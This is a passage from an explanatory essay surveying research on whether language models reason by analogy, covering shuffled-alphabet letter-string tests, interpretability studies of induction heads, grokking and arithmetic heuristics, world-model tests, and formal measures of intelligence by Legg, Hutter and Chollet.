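Melanie Mitchell, one of Copycat's designers, and Martha Lewis tested more alphabets. Their conference paper, *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024), compared people with three GPT models and found that shuffling lowered only the models' accuracy. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024), which appeared in a journal in 2025, extended the work to 28 alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, as well as the ordinary one and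 several made of symbols. They recruited 263 people online, who solved 14 problems each. The figures below are average accuracy across alphabets, and the columns show how many further differences the solver had to handle, such as a longer string or a reversed order.

| Solver | No further difference | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75% | 36% | 32% | 26% |
| GPT-3 | 49% | 33% | 19% | 16% |
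| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 18% | 13% | 8% |
| GPT-4 | 45% | 27% | 22% | 20% |

On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with unfamiliar ones, especially those made of symbols. But people's accuracy halved when the second string also differed in one way besides its alphabet.

Lewis and Mitchell also sorted samples of the wrong answers. About 39% of people's errors followed a different but valid rule, such as copying a letter literally, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. The GPT models sometimes used the ordinary alphabet instead of the one in the prompt, a mistake to be expected from a solver that relies on familiar sequences. Very few people made this mistake.

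### Moving the blank and swapping the answers

Lewis and Mitchell made two new versions of the digit matrices and tested 301 people. In one, the blank could be anywhere in the grid instead of always at the bottom right. In the other, symbols replaced the digits.

| Solver | Original | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 48% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 48% | 79% |

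The models did nearly as well with symbols as with digits, so they were not depending on familiar numbers. Moving the blank lowered their scores by about 33 points, even though the rules stayed the same. GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine positions of a simple matrix, so it seems to have understood the question.

Lewis and Mitchell tested GPT-4 and 245 people on 18 sets of stories. GPT-4 chose the right story all 18 times when that story came first, and 13 times when it came second. People scored 78% in both orders. If order didn't matter to GPT-4, there would be only about a 1 in 22 chance that its five mistakes would all fall in the same order. This is modest evidence that order matters, but GPT-4 had the same bias in Webb and colleagues' own test, with 16 correct answers out of 18 in one order and 11 in the other.

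Lewis and Mitchell also noticed that the correct story often matched the original sentence by sentence, so a solver might choose it for its wording. When they rewrote the correct stories to remove this resemblance, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72% and people's fell from 78% to 70%, so people may have relied on the wording too. Lewis and Mitchell acknowledge that 18 stories are too few to tell whether the change really affected the models more than people.

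### Was GPT-4 just bad at counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that shuffled alphabets test more than analogy. They argue that the solver must also count precisely to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and that language models often count badly.

The researchers gave one-place problems to 99 people and two-place problems to 97 others, using Hodel and West's alphabet. GPT-4 alone got 21.7% right. Letting it reason in writing before answering helped somewhat, but it still did much worse than people. A version that could write and run code did about as well as people, but its accuracy was only 22.5% when it was told not to use code, so the improvement came from using code.

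GPT-4 received no instructions on how to use the code. On the problem worked through above, it wrote a program that found the positions of q, a, h and v, counting from zero, as 12, 13, 14 and 15. In the changed string, the last letter was at position 17. GPT-4 concluded that the last letter moves forward by two, and wrote another program that applied this rule to kwbf. Hodel and West had published their problems before this version of GPT-4's training data ended, so Webb and colleagues also tried a new alphabet and got nearly identical results.

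Lewis and Mitchell reject the counting explanation because, they argue, a solver doesn't need to know that v is the 16th letter, only what "next" means in the alphabet on the page. They had tested whether the models understood this by asking which letter came before or after a given one. GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time, and the previous letter at least 97% of the time. They add that Hofstadter and Mitchell designed letter strings to have nothing to do with arithmetic.

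In a different check, Webb and colleagues asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were, with distances of up to two places in either direction, and it was right only 10.8% of the time. An analogy requires both measuring a gap, as in step 2 of the worked problem, and finding a neighbour, as in step 4. GPT-4 may therefore have been able to apply a rule but not to work it out from the example. Webb and colleagues can argue that this is a counting problem. Lewis and Mitchell can argue that noticing how two letters are related is the main part of the analogy, so a solver that can't do it can't do the analogy.

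If counting is a side task in these problems, letting GPT-4 use code is like allowing calculators in a physics exam, which isn't testing arithmetic. But the code also changed the form of the problem by replacing an odd string of letters with the numbers 12, 13, 14, 15. GPT-4 had surely seen those numbers in order often, so it might have solved the number problem from habit rather than by analogy. Webb and colleagues answer that people also solve unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones, and that GPT-4 chose the conversion itself. This is a fair point about the choice of method, but it supports a claim only about GPT-4 with a code tool. Their control confirms that GPT-4 could not do these problems reliably without one.

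Webb and colleagues suspected that counting was an obstacle for GPT-4, and found that it did much better when it could use code. Beck's gibbons also did much better once he removed a suspected obstacle. A cleaner control would print each letter's position beside it in the prompt. If counting is the only obstacle, GPT-4 should then do as well without code as with it.

The error counts in Webb, Holyoak and Lu's 2024 preprint of the same article also give some support to the counting explanation. With code, GPT-4 solved 40 of 60 one-place problems and 30 of 60 two-place problems. It failed nine of the ten problems about extending a sequence by skipping a letter, and in those nine it did not use code to measure the gap. Other errors had nothing to do with counting. GPT-4 failed all 20 problems about fixing a wrong letter, though 16 of its answers followed another valid rule, such as putting a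 particular letter in a particular place.

Trouble with counting also can't explain the results outside the letter strings. Choosing between two stories takes no counting, and GPT-4 could locate the blank that lowered its score on the matrices. So the models of that period had at least one weakness that a code tool would not obviously fix.

### An open model, and children

OpenAI withdrew GPT-3 before Lewis and Mitchell could run it on every problem. Researchers can avoid this by using open models, whose weights anyone can download and keep. In a replication of the 2022 study, de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) gave the same matrices and letter strings to an open model, Mixtral-8x7B, and used a larger set of stories. The original effects held in direction and statistical significance for the matrices and stories, but not for the letter strings, where Mixtral did not beat people. Outperforming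 students on letter strings was therefore a feature of GPT-3 and not of language models in general.

In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Claire Stevenson, Pafford, Mitchell and colleagues compared four models with 42 children aged seven to nine and 62 adults, testing each model 55 times. Each child, adult and model got the same five puzzles in three alphabets: Latin, Greek, and a list of symbols beginning * @ % ! ^ # ~ $ {. In the symbol version of the easiest puzzle, * @ changes to * %, so changing ~ $ in the same way gives ~ {.

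| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude-3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

Only GPT-4o and Llama clearly beat the children in the Latin alphabet, and every model did worse than the children with symbols. The children did as well on an alphabet they had never seen as on the Latin one, so the Latin scores alone don't show that GPT-4o reasons better than an eight-year-old.

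Stevenson and colleagues also asked the models to name the letter or symbol one or two places before or after another. Llama did this well in Latin and Greek but not with symbols, so trouble with the order may explain much of the drop in its analogy score. Claude-3.5 did about equally well in all three alphabets, so not knowing the order is a poor explanation for the 22-point drop in its analogy score from Latin to symbols.

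The comparison was not entirely equal. Stevenson and colleagues limited each model's answers to ten tokens, which left no room for written reasoning, while the children and adults could think before answering. But the models got a solved example that the people did not. The experiment is good evidence about quick answers from 2024 models, and weaker evidence about models that have learned to reason in writing before answering.

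### Models tested in 2026

In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (November 2026), Long, Xu and Parhi tested five newer models on Webb and colleagues' shuffled-alphabet problems. They gave each model 1,200 problems, 100 for each combination of problem type and step size.

| Model | One place | Two places |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99% | 97% |
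| Kimi-K3 | 91% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64% | 63% |
| GLM-5.3 | 59% | 30% |

The people in Webb and colleagues' study averaged 51.5% on the two-place problems. Four of the five models scored higher, and GPT-5.4 got nearly everything right. Long and colleagues do not mention giving the models a code tool. Even when set to do little reasoning before answering, GPT-5.4 got 89% of the one-place problems right. These results refute the claim that language models in general cannot solve analogies in a shuffled alphabet.

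The averages hide very uneven results. Qwen averaged 63% on the two-place problems, but it fixed a wrong letter only 3% of the time and averaged about 75% on the other five types. DeepSeek scored only 30% on sorting and averaged 85% on the rest. A middling average can mean that a model does everything moderately well, or that it does most things well and one thing hardly at all. In either case, the average doesn't place "the ability to reason by analogy" at a particular point on a scale.

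Long and colleagues acknowledge that they used one alphabet and six types of change, did not equalise how much computing each model used, and borrowed the scores for people from the earlier study. The benchmark has also been public for some time, so companies could have included it in their training data, knowingly or not. Testing with a new alphabet would have removed this doubt with almost no extra work. Training on the benchmark wouldn't fully explain the pattern, since all five companies could have had the same access and their models' scores differ by up to 68 points.

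The human scores also depend on who takes the test, so a model may score above one group of people and below another. Hodel and West's students did about as well on the two-place shuffled problems as on the originals, while Webb and colleagues' online participants found two places much harder than one. In Lewis and Mitchell's replication of the original letter strings, people recruited online did better than the Los Angeles students on the simplest problems.

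### Right answers from the wrong rule

A solver can get the right answer using a rule that would fail on the next problem. Beger, Mitchell and colleagues tested for this in 2025 with ConceptARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle concerns one simple concept, such as inside and outside. ConceptARC is based on ARC, a harder benchmark on which models have made rapid progress.

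Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes a study in which researchers asked people and three models, OpenAI's o3, a Claude model and a Gemini model, to state the rule as well as produce the grid. When the models got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In the remaining cases, the models gave a rule that didn't match the examples, or one that matched them without using the intended concept.

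One puzzle was about horizontal and vertical shapes, and nearly everyone described it that way. The rule from o3 ignored both shape and direction and did not fit the examples, but it happened to produce the right grid. Gemini's rule, which used the numbers that stood for the colours, fit the examples but produced the wrong grid.

A model might make up its stated rule after answering, as people sometimes do. Mitchell replies that the rules almost always described the grid the model produced, whether or not that grid was correct. This is some evidence that the rule and the answer come from the same process, although a model could also accurately describe an answer it had reached another way. She calls such rules a first approximation to the mechanism.

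Calling Gemini's rule unintended is also questionable, because the models received grids of numbers, in which 8 meant light blue, while people saw colours. A solver that receives only numbers can reasonably look for a pattern in them. Researchers could test the rules by assigning light blue a different number and running the puzzles again. A rule about the value 8 should then fail, while a rule about horizontal shapes should still work.

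Accuracy can also understate a model's ability. When the researchers gave the models pictures instead of numbers, accuracy was low, but the models sometimes stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it because they had misjudged the size of the grid.

### The counting horse

Mitchell uses Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, to illustrate the danger of trusting right answers. Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. Observers suspected a trick by his trainer, but Hans could still answer when the trainer was away, and a 1904 study concluded that his abilities were real. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans with questioners who did not know the answers, and with questioners whose faces Hans could not see. Hans failed both tests. He had been watching people's faces, and he stopped tapping when their expressions changed slightly as he reached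 the right number.

The equivalent for a language model is a clue in the question that gives away the answer. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell describes an AI system that was good at answering questions about diagrams in scientific papers. When the researchers removed the diagrams, the system could still answer from the wording of the questions alone.

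Mitchell recommends that AI researchers borrow methods from people who study infants and animals, who also can't explain their thinking. Mitchell published her advice in 2026 as *Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models*. Her principles are:

1. Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in whatever you test.
2. Doubt every explanation, including your own, and run controls for the alternatives.
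3. Vary the test items to see whether success carries over.
4. Investigate how the system gets its answers.
5. Separate what a system can do from what a particular test lets it demonstrate.
6. Study the failures, and publish negative results.

Her example of the second principle is a 2007 study of babies. Babies watched a puppet try to climb a hill while one character pushed it up and another pushed it down, then usually reached for the helper. The researchers concluded that babies prefer those who help. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top after being helped. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, the babies preferred the character who pushed the climber down. The original lead author responded with new experiments in 2015. In 2024 a repeat of the study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

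In the dispute over GPT-3, each side likewise proposed an explanation and tested it. Hodel and West suspected that the model was relying on memory, so they shuffled the alphabet. Webb and colleagues suspected that the resulting errors came from trouble with counting, so they let a model run code. Mitchell thinks this kind of exchange is too rare in AI research, where people often look down on replications.

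The fifth principle can be used to excuse failures as well as to doubt successes. The psychologist Jean Piaget thought that babies under about nine months don't know that hidden objects still exist, because they don't search for them. Many later psychologists think that younger babies do know, but forget or can't coordinate the movements needed to search. Webb and colleagues defend GPT-4 in the same way, attributing its failures to trouble with counting. Mitchell accepts the principle and disputes only whether counting is a separate obstacle in this case.

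Changing the alphabet is a particularly useful control because training data now covers so much. In the Quanta interview, Mitchell says that she doesn't know how to talk about transfer when a model has trained on nearly everything in a field. But the 26 letters have about 4 × 10^26 possible orders, so a researcher who shuffles them can be almost certain that the model has never seen the resulting order. The model then can't answer correctly by remembering that problem, but it may still use a procedure that it learned for letter puzzles and can't apply elsewhere. This becomes more likely as researchers publish more such puzzles. Testing for such a procedure requires a new kind of analogy, as digit matrices were in 2022.

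## Studies of what happens inside the models

Even tests that use a new kind of analogy measure only a system's answers, and a system can produce good answers without keeping track of the problem at all. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random always makes a legal move when no column is full. If each column has room for 1,000 discs, no column is full in more than 99% of possible positions. On a test that checked only whether the next move was legal, this program would therefore score almost as high as one that kept track of every disc.

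### Changing a part and predicting the answer

Researchers can read every number inside a neural network and change any of them, which nobody can do with a brain. A typical experiment has three steps:

1. Find a component, such as an attention head, whose activity fits a hypothesis about how the network solves a problem.
2. Switch it off, or replace its output with the output it produced for a different prompt.
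3. Check whether the answer changes as the hypothesis predicts, and whether changing other components has the same effect.

If a model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas by first identifying the state as Texas, replacing its internal representation of Texas with that of California should make it answer "Sacramento". A model that only links "Dallas" directly to "Austin" has no Texas step to change.

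Researchers also use probes, small programs that learn to read a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. A successful probe shows that those numbers contain the fact, but not that the network uses it.

### Continuing a repeated pattern

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose a passage mentions Michael Jordan and later reaches the word "Michael" again. Two heads work together:

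1. When the network processes "Jordan", a head in an early layer looks one token back and adds to Jordan's vector the information that it came after "Michael".
2. At the second "Michael", a head in a later layer, the induction head, searches for a token that came after "Michael". It finds "Jordan" and raises the probability that "Jordan" comes next.

The network doesn't need a stored link between "Michael" and "Jordan" to do this, and the same two steps work for random tokens that never occur together in the training data. The procedure has variables that can stand for anything, so Sloman would count it as a rule. But it also works by finding a match and copying what came next, which is close to what Gigerenzer and Regier call association. Even this simple mechanism is not clearly either association or reasoning.

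Olsson and colleagues followed 34 networks through training and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed early, just as the networks became much better at using the earlier part of a passage to predict the later part. In small networks, switching the heads off greatly reduced this ability. In large networks, the evidence was mainly that the heads and the ability appeared together. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers switched off every induction head in three models that were learning patterns in artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance, so it presumably also used another method.

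### Turning words into variables

An induction head can't help when the next word depends on a pattern rather than a repeated pair of words. Take the sequences "cup moon cup", "tree lamp tree" and "fish road ___". The missing word is "fish", because the third word in each sequence repeats the first. But "road" has not appeared before, so the head has nothing to copy. In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues tested seven-month-old babies on patterns like this, using arbitrary items so that the babies couldn't rely on familiar associations.

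Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave such sequences to Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, which got 95% of them right. They identified three sets of attention heads, which would handle this example as follows:

1. In the early layers, heads at the second "cup" look back to the first "cup" and record its position in the sequence, with little information about the word itself. This marks the third item as "same as the first", which we can call A. The same happens at the second "tree".
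2. In the middle layers, heads at the end of the prompt look back at the third item of each finished sequence. Both carry the mark A, so the heads predict that A comes next.
3. In the later layers, heads look for the word that fills role A in the unfinished sequence, find "fish", and raise its probability.

To test this account, the researchers paired prompts in which the same word played different roles. Our example would be paired with "moon cup cup", "lamp tree tree", "road fish" and a blank. Here the third word repeats the second, so the answer is again "fish". If the early heads carry roles, copying their output from this prompt into the first one should make the model repeat the second word there and answer "road". Copying the output did move the model towards "road". The shift could not be explained by copying over the other prompt's answer, because "fish" is correct in both prompts.

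Switching off the heads with the strongest effects also quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. The researchers had to switch off almost all of the least relevant heads in the same layers to do as much damage. The middle heads were mostly different from ordinary induction heads, and the correlation between the two scores was only 0.13.

This is good evidence that a large model can map relations and ignore surface features, which the sceptics in the dispute over GPT-3 doubted. But it covers only sameness, the easiest relation for attention to detect because attention compares vectors for similarity. The letter puzzles also need relations such as "two places later". Yang and colleagues also found that the variables kept some trace of the particular words. They suggest this may be why models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others even when the logic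 is the same.

### From memorising sums to calculating them

A network can also change its method during training. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer network on addition modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. For example, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 past a full turn. There are 12,769 possible sums, and the network trained repeatedly on 30% of them. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, it got almost all the others right too, a delayed improvement called grokking.

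When Nanda and colleagues examined the trained network, they found that it was adding angles:

1. It turns each number into an angle, so that 55 becomes 55/113 of a full turn.
2. It combines the two angles with formulas from school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. A full turn leads back to the start, so sums above 112 wrap round automatically.
3. It scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), where a and b are the numbers and w sets the speed of the clock. The score is highest when c is the right answer.

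One slow clock would barely separate neighbouring answers. For 55 + 71, the right answer, 13, would score 1 and the wrong answer, 14, would score 0.998. The network therefore uses five clocks, which turn 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as fast, and adds their scores. If the clocks counted equally, 13 would score 5 and 14 about −2. When the researchers removed these five frequencies, performance fell to chance. When they removed all the others, performance improved slightly.

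They then looked for the clock method in saved copies of the network from earlier in training. The network did not use it for the first 1,400 passes. Between 1,400 and 9,400 the method grew steadily, while the score on unseen sums stayed flat. After that, the memorised answers faded and the score jumped. The training included a penalty on large weights, and the clock method needs smaller weights than a memorised list. Without some such penalty, the network never switched to the clock method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of such research, describes Varma and colleagues' explanation of grokking as a competition between the two methods. Their explanation correctly predicted that a network could also lose the general method if training continued on too few examples.

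At pass 9,000, the network had already built most of a general method, but its test scores still looked like those of a pure memoriser. So a sudden jump in a score is weak evidence that an ability is all or nothing. This network did only one task, and analysing it took a lot of manual work. But larger models sometimes use similar geometry. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) cites a finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line by rotating its representation of how many characters it has written.

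### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

General-purpose language models seem to do ordinary arithmetic less neatly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models, including Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, answered problems such as 226 − 68 without writing out steps. They focused on neurons, units that each output a single number. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough for accurate answers.

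One neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. When the correct answer is 158, each neuron that fits the problem makes 158 a little more likely, and together they make it the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and place it between memorising sums and following an algorithm. A rule of this kind covers far more problems than a memorised sum does, since about 26,000 subtractions of whole numbers up to 1,000 have a result from 150 to 180.

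The researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. On problems where the rule applied, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points. It didn't fall further partly because other rules still favoured the right answer. The problems the model got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons than the ones it got right, but together those neurons gave less support to the correct answer.

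Such a bag of rules would need only small changes to become an algorithm. If one rule always found the right range of ten numbers, say 150 to 159, and another always found the last digit, the two would make up a complete method of subtraction. Llama's rules fall short because they have gaps. For example, a neuron may respond to most even first numbers but miss a few. In Pythia-6.9B, a model with public copies from different stages of training, more training did not replace the rules with something better. The rules already accounted for most of its arithmetic when it first became good at it, and they grew stronger until training ended.

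The study covers only answers that a model gives immediately, so the rules it describes are more like a person's first thought than a worked-out answer. These models also read a number such as 226 as a single token, so they can't easily subtract digit by digit as children learn to do. A model that writes out its working, or runs a program, can avoid the gaps.

### Good directions from a bad map

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts well has also learned the structure of the world it describes. They trained networks from scratch on turn-by-turn directions between places in Manhattan. Some were trained only on shortest routes, some on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and some on random walks. All the networks nearly always predicted a legal next turn. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new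 pairs of places.

The researchers then took pairs of different routes that reached the same intersection on the way to the same destination. A network with a consistent map should allow the same onward routes in both cases. The researchers also forced detours by replacing some of the networks' turns with random legal ones.

| Training routes | Probe finds the current intersection | Same onward routes allowed | Valid trips, no detours | Valid trips, 10% of turns replaced | Valid trips, 50% of turns replaced |
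|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 92% | 5% | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

When the researchers drew the map implied by the random-walk network's directions, it contained streets running in impossible directions and streets that would have to pass over others. For comparison, they added random errors to correct directions at the same rate as the network's own errors. The resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so the network's mistakes were not just occasional random errors.

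The test of onward routes is strict because a single difference between the two cases counts as a failure. It also depends on a cut-off for how probable a turn must be to count as one the network allows. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) calls such cut-offs sensitive and proposes a test that avoids them, using sequences designed to expose errors. The detour results don't depend on a cut-off and are the best evidence that the first two networks lacked a usable map.

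General-purpose models also failed the strict test. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people in three chairs when the clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it treated those sets alike only 21% of the time.

Research on the board game Othello gives a more favourable picture. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of legal moves, without showing it a board or the rules. Probes could recover the positions of the discs from the network's internal numbers. When the researchers changed a disc in that internal record, the network made moves that were legal on the altered board. This is better evidence than the Manhattan probe because it shows that the network used the record. Other researchers, however, have described the network's model of the game as fragmented. Vafa and colleagues found that a network trained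 on computer-generated games treated matching positions consistently, while one trained on championship games did badly and failed as soon as the researchers forced unexpected moves.

### How training data affects the method

In both cases, training on random behavior rather than skilled behavior produced the better model of the world. Random walks through Manhattan and random Othello moves cover situations that skilled drivers and players avoid. A network trained only on sensible routes can rely on shortcuts that fail elsewhere.

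Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested the effect of variety directly. They trained small networks on puzzles like "cup moon cup". To check whether a network used variables, they replaced its internal record of one role with the other and counted how often its answer switched to match the other rule. The answer almost never switched after training on 200 examples, and always switched after 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two rules, it switched 5% of the time. This rose to nearly 100% with 500 tokens and the same two rules, and to 95% with 100 tokens and ten rules.

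In some of the training data, each token always played the same role, so a network could learn which tokens belonged where and ignore the pattern. Networks with small vocabularies did this. They solved new puzzles of the same sort almost perfectly but failed when the researchers reversed the roles. Networks with larger vocabularies passed both tests. With longer training, networks with small vocabularies also switched from a shortcut to using variables, much as the modular addition network switched from memorizing to calculating.

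Changing the design of the network mattered much less. Even plain networks with no attention learned to use variables. These results count against both the claim that a transformer can only match surface patterns and the idea that its design guarantees anything better. The small networks identified roles in a similar way to Llama but, unlike Llama, applied the rule by rotating their internal representations, so a large model's training may lead to yet another method.

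Researchers can't vary the training data of a large model so freely, but they can estimate which documents mattered for a given answer. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* for two models with 7 and 35 billion parameters from Cohere, where several of them worked. For each of 5 million training documents, they estimated how much the probability of the model's answer would have changed if the document had been given more weight in training. They compared factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, with simple mathematics, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points.

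| Finding | Factual questions | Mathematical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer found in the 500 most influential documents, smaller model | 55% of questions | 7% of questions |
| Answer found in the 500 most influential documents, larger model | 30% of questions | None |
| Documents that influenced one question | Mostly different from those for other questions | Often the same as for other questions of the same type |

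For slopes, the 100 most influential documents included ones that gave the formula in code or mathematical notation for 16 of the 20 questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger. So the models seem to have learned how to find a slope from documents that explain it, rather than from documents where the same problem was already solved. Steps from the arithmetic answers appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents, but the documents containing them had little influence.

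The 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data, so the answers might have come from rare documents outside that sample. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such basic sums. Some of the overlap between questions came from how the steps were laid out. The researchers also don't deny that models sometimes retrieve memorised answers.

Their results concern where a model learned a procedure, not how it carries out each step, so they are compatible with the finding that models do arithmetic by rules of thumb. A model could learn from explanations to subtract the coordinates and then divide, and still use rules of thumb for each subtraction.

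### Three layers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use such findings to argue that we should stop asking whether language models understand, yes or no. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections, and distinguish three layers:

1. Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of one thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they made it ten times stronger than its normal maximum, the model said that it *was* the bridge.
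2. State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco, and can keep track of changes, as the Othello network does with its board.
3. Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a rule that covers them all. Their main example is the modular addition network.

These layers don't rank whole systems. The modular addition network reaches the top layer but can only add numbers on a clock, while Claude 3 Sonnet can discuss bridges in several languages. The network also seems to skip the middle layer, unless memorised sums count as knowledge of the state of the world. Llama3-70B is a better example, because different researchers examined it on two tasks and found that it uses variables for "cup moon cup" but a bag of rules for subtraction. Beckmann and Queloz would accept this, since they say we should ask which mechanism handles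 a given task, not where language models as a class belong.

The layers are more useful for comparing ways of doing a single task, though a system may use more than one way. After 5,000 passes, for example, the modular addition network contained both memorised sums and a growing general method. The Othello network seems to rely less on its internal board near the end of a game, when few legal moves remain and simpler rules may be enough.

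The layers replace a single question about understanding with many smaller yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model uses variables for a particular puzzle. Researchers can test these, and the answer is sometimes "partly", as with Llama's variables, which keep traces of the words.

Another problem with the top layer is that a pocket calculator also applies one compact rule to every multiplication, yet hardly anyone thinks it understands multiplication. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the network learned its rule from examples, whereas engineers built in the calculator's rule. But then two machines that do the same calculations in the same way could differ in understanding because of how they acquired the method, and no study of their insides would reveal the difference.

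## Scores on general tests, and whether they form one scale

Two formal definitions of intelligence differ on whether it matters how a system acquired its abilities. One, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, measures only how well a system performs across a vast range of situations. The other, by François Chollet, then at Google, measures how little knowledge and practice the system needed to gain its abilities. Both produce a number, so under either one intelligence is a matter of degree.

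### Success in every possible environment

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An environment here is anything that receives an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a game that pays for wins. The rewards in any environment add up to at most 1. An agent π then has the score

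Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could describe. V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, given 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58.

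Three invented environments show how the sum behaves. In the first, pulling the left of two levers always earns a reward. In the second, a move earns a reward only if it differs from the previous one. The third is chess. If their shortest descriptions take one, two and three bits (real ones would be much longer), their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. One agent acts at random, a second plays perfect chess but can do nothing else, and a third keeps a table of which action has worked best, chooses that action nine times in ten, and otherwise acts at random.

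| Agent | Levers | Alternating | Chess | Score with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | Score with weights 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Chess program | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Table learner | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.24 |

No agent scores zero, not even the random one, because an agent would have to earn nothing in every environment to do so. By this measure language models certainly have some intelligence, but so does almost everything else that acts. With the first set of weights, the table learner scores higher than the chess program. Legg and Hutter likewise rank a simple learner of this kind above Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Reversing the weights puts the chess program first.

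Nobody would choose the reversed weights for their simplicity, but how simple something is depends on the language used to describe it. A computer with chess built in as a single instruction could describe chess in very few bits. Legg and Hutter reply that switching from one general-purpose computer to another changes every K by at most a fixed number of bits, and that this number is small for reasonable machines. Yet a difference of only ten bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats their suggestion of using the machine with the fewest internal states, which is sensible but still a convention.

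No program can compute K for every environment, so *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the formula as a theoretical definition that cannot evaluate real agents directly. Legg and Hutter were unsure how well a person would score, because much of the brain specialises in handling information from the senses, and they wondered whether some learning programs might come close.

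### How efficiently a system learns

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objected to measuring intelligence by skill, because a developer can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge or enough training data. When a person plays chess well, we can infer general intelligence, since nobody is born knowing chess and the person must have used general abilities to learn it. The inference fails for a chess program, whose skill came from its programmers. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Leaving aside how much each task matters, a task contributes

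skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The last three quantities are fractions of the information in the shortest program that does the task well enough. Prior knowledge is the fraction the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives during practice. Generalisation difficulty is the fraction found in neither the system's starting state nor the simplest solution to the practice examples.

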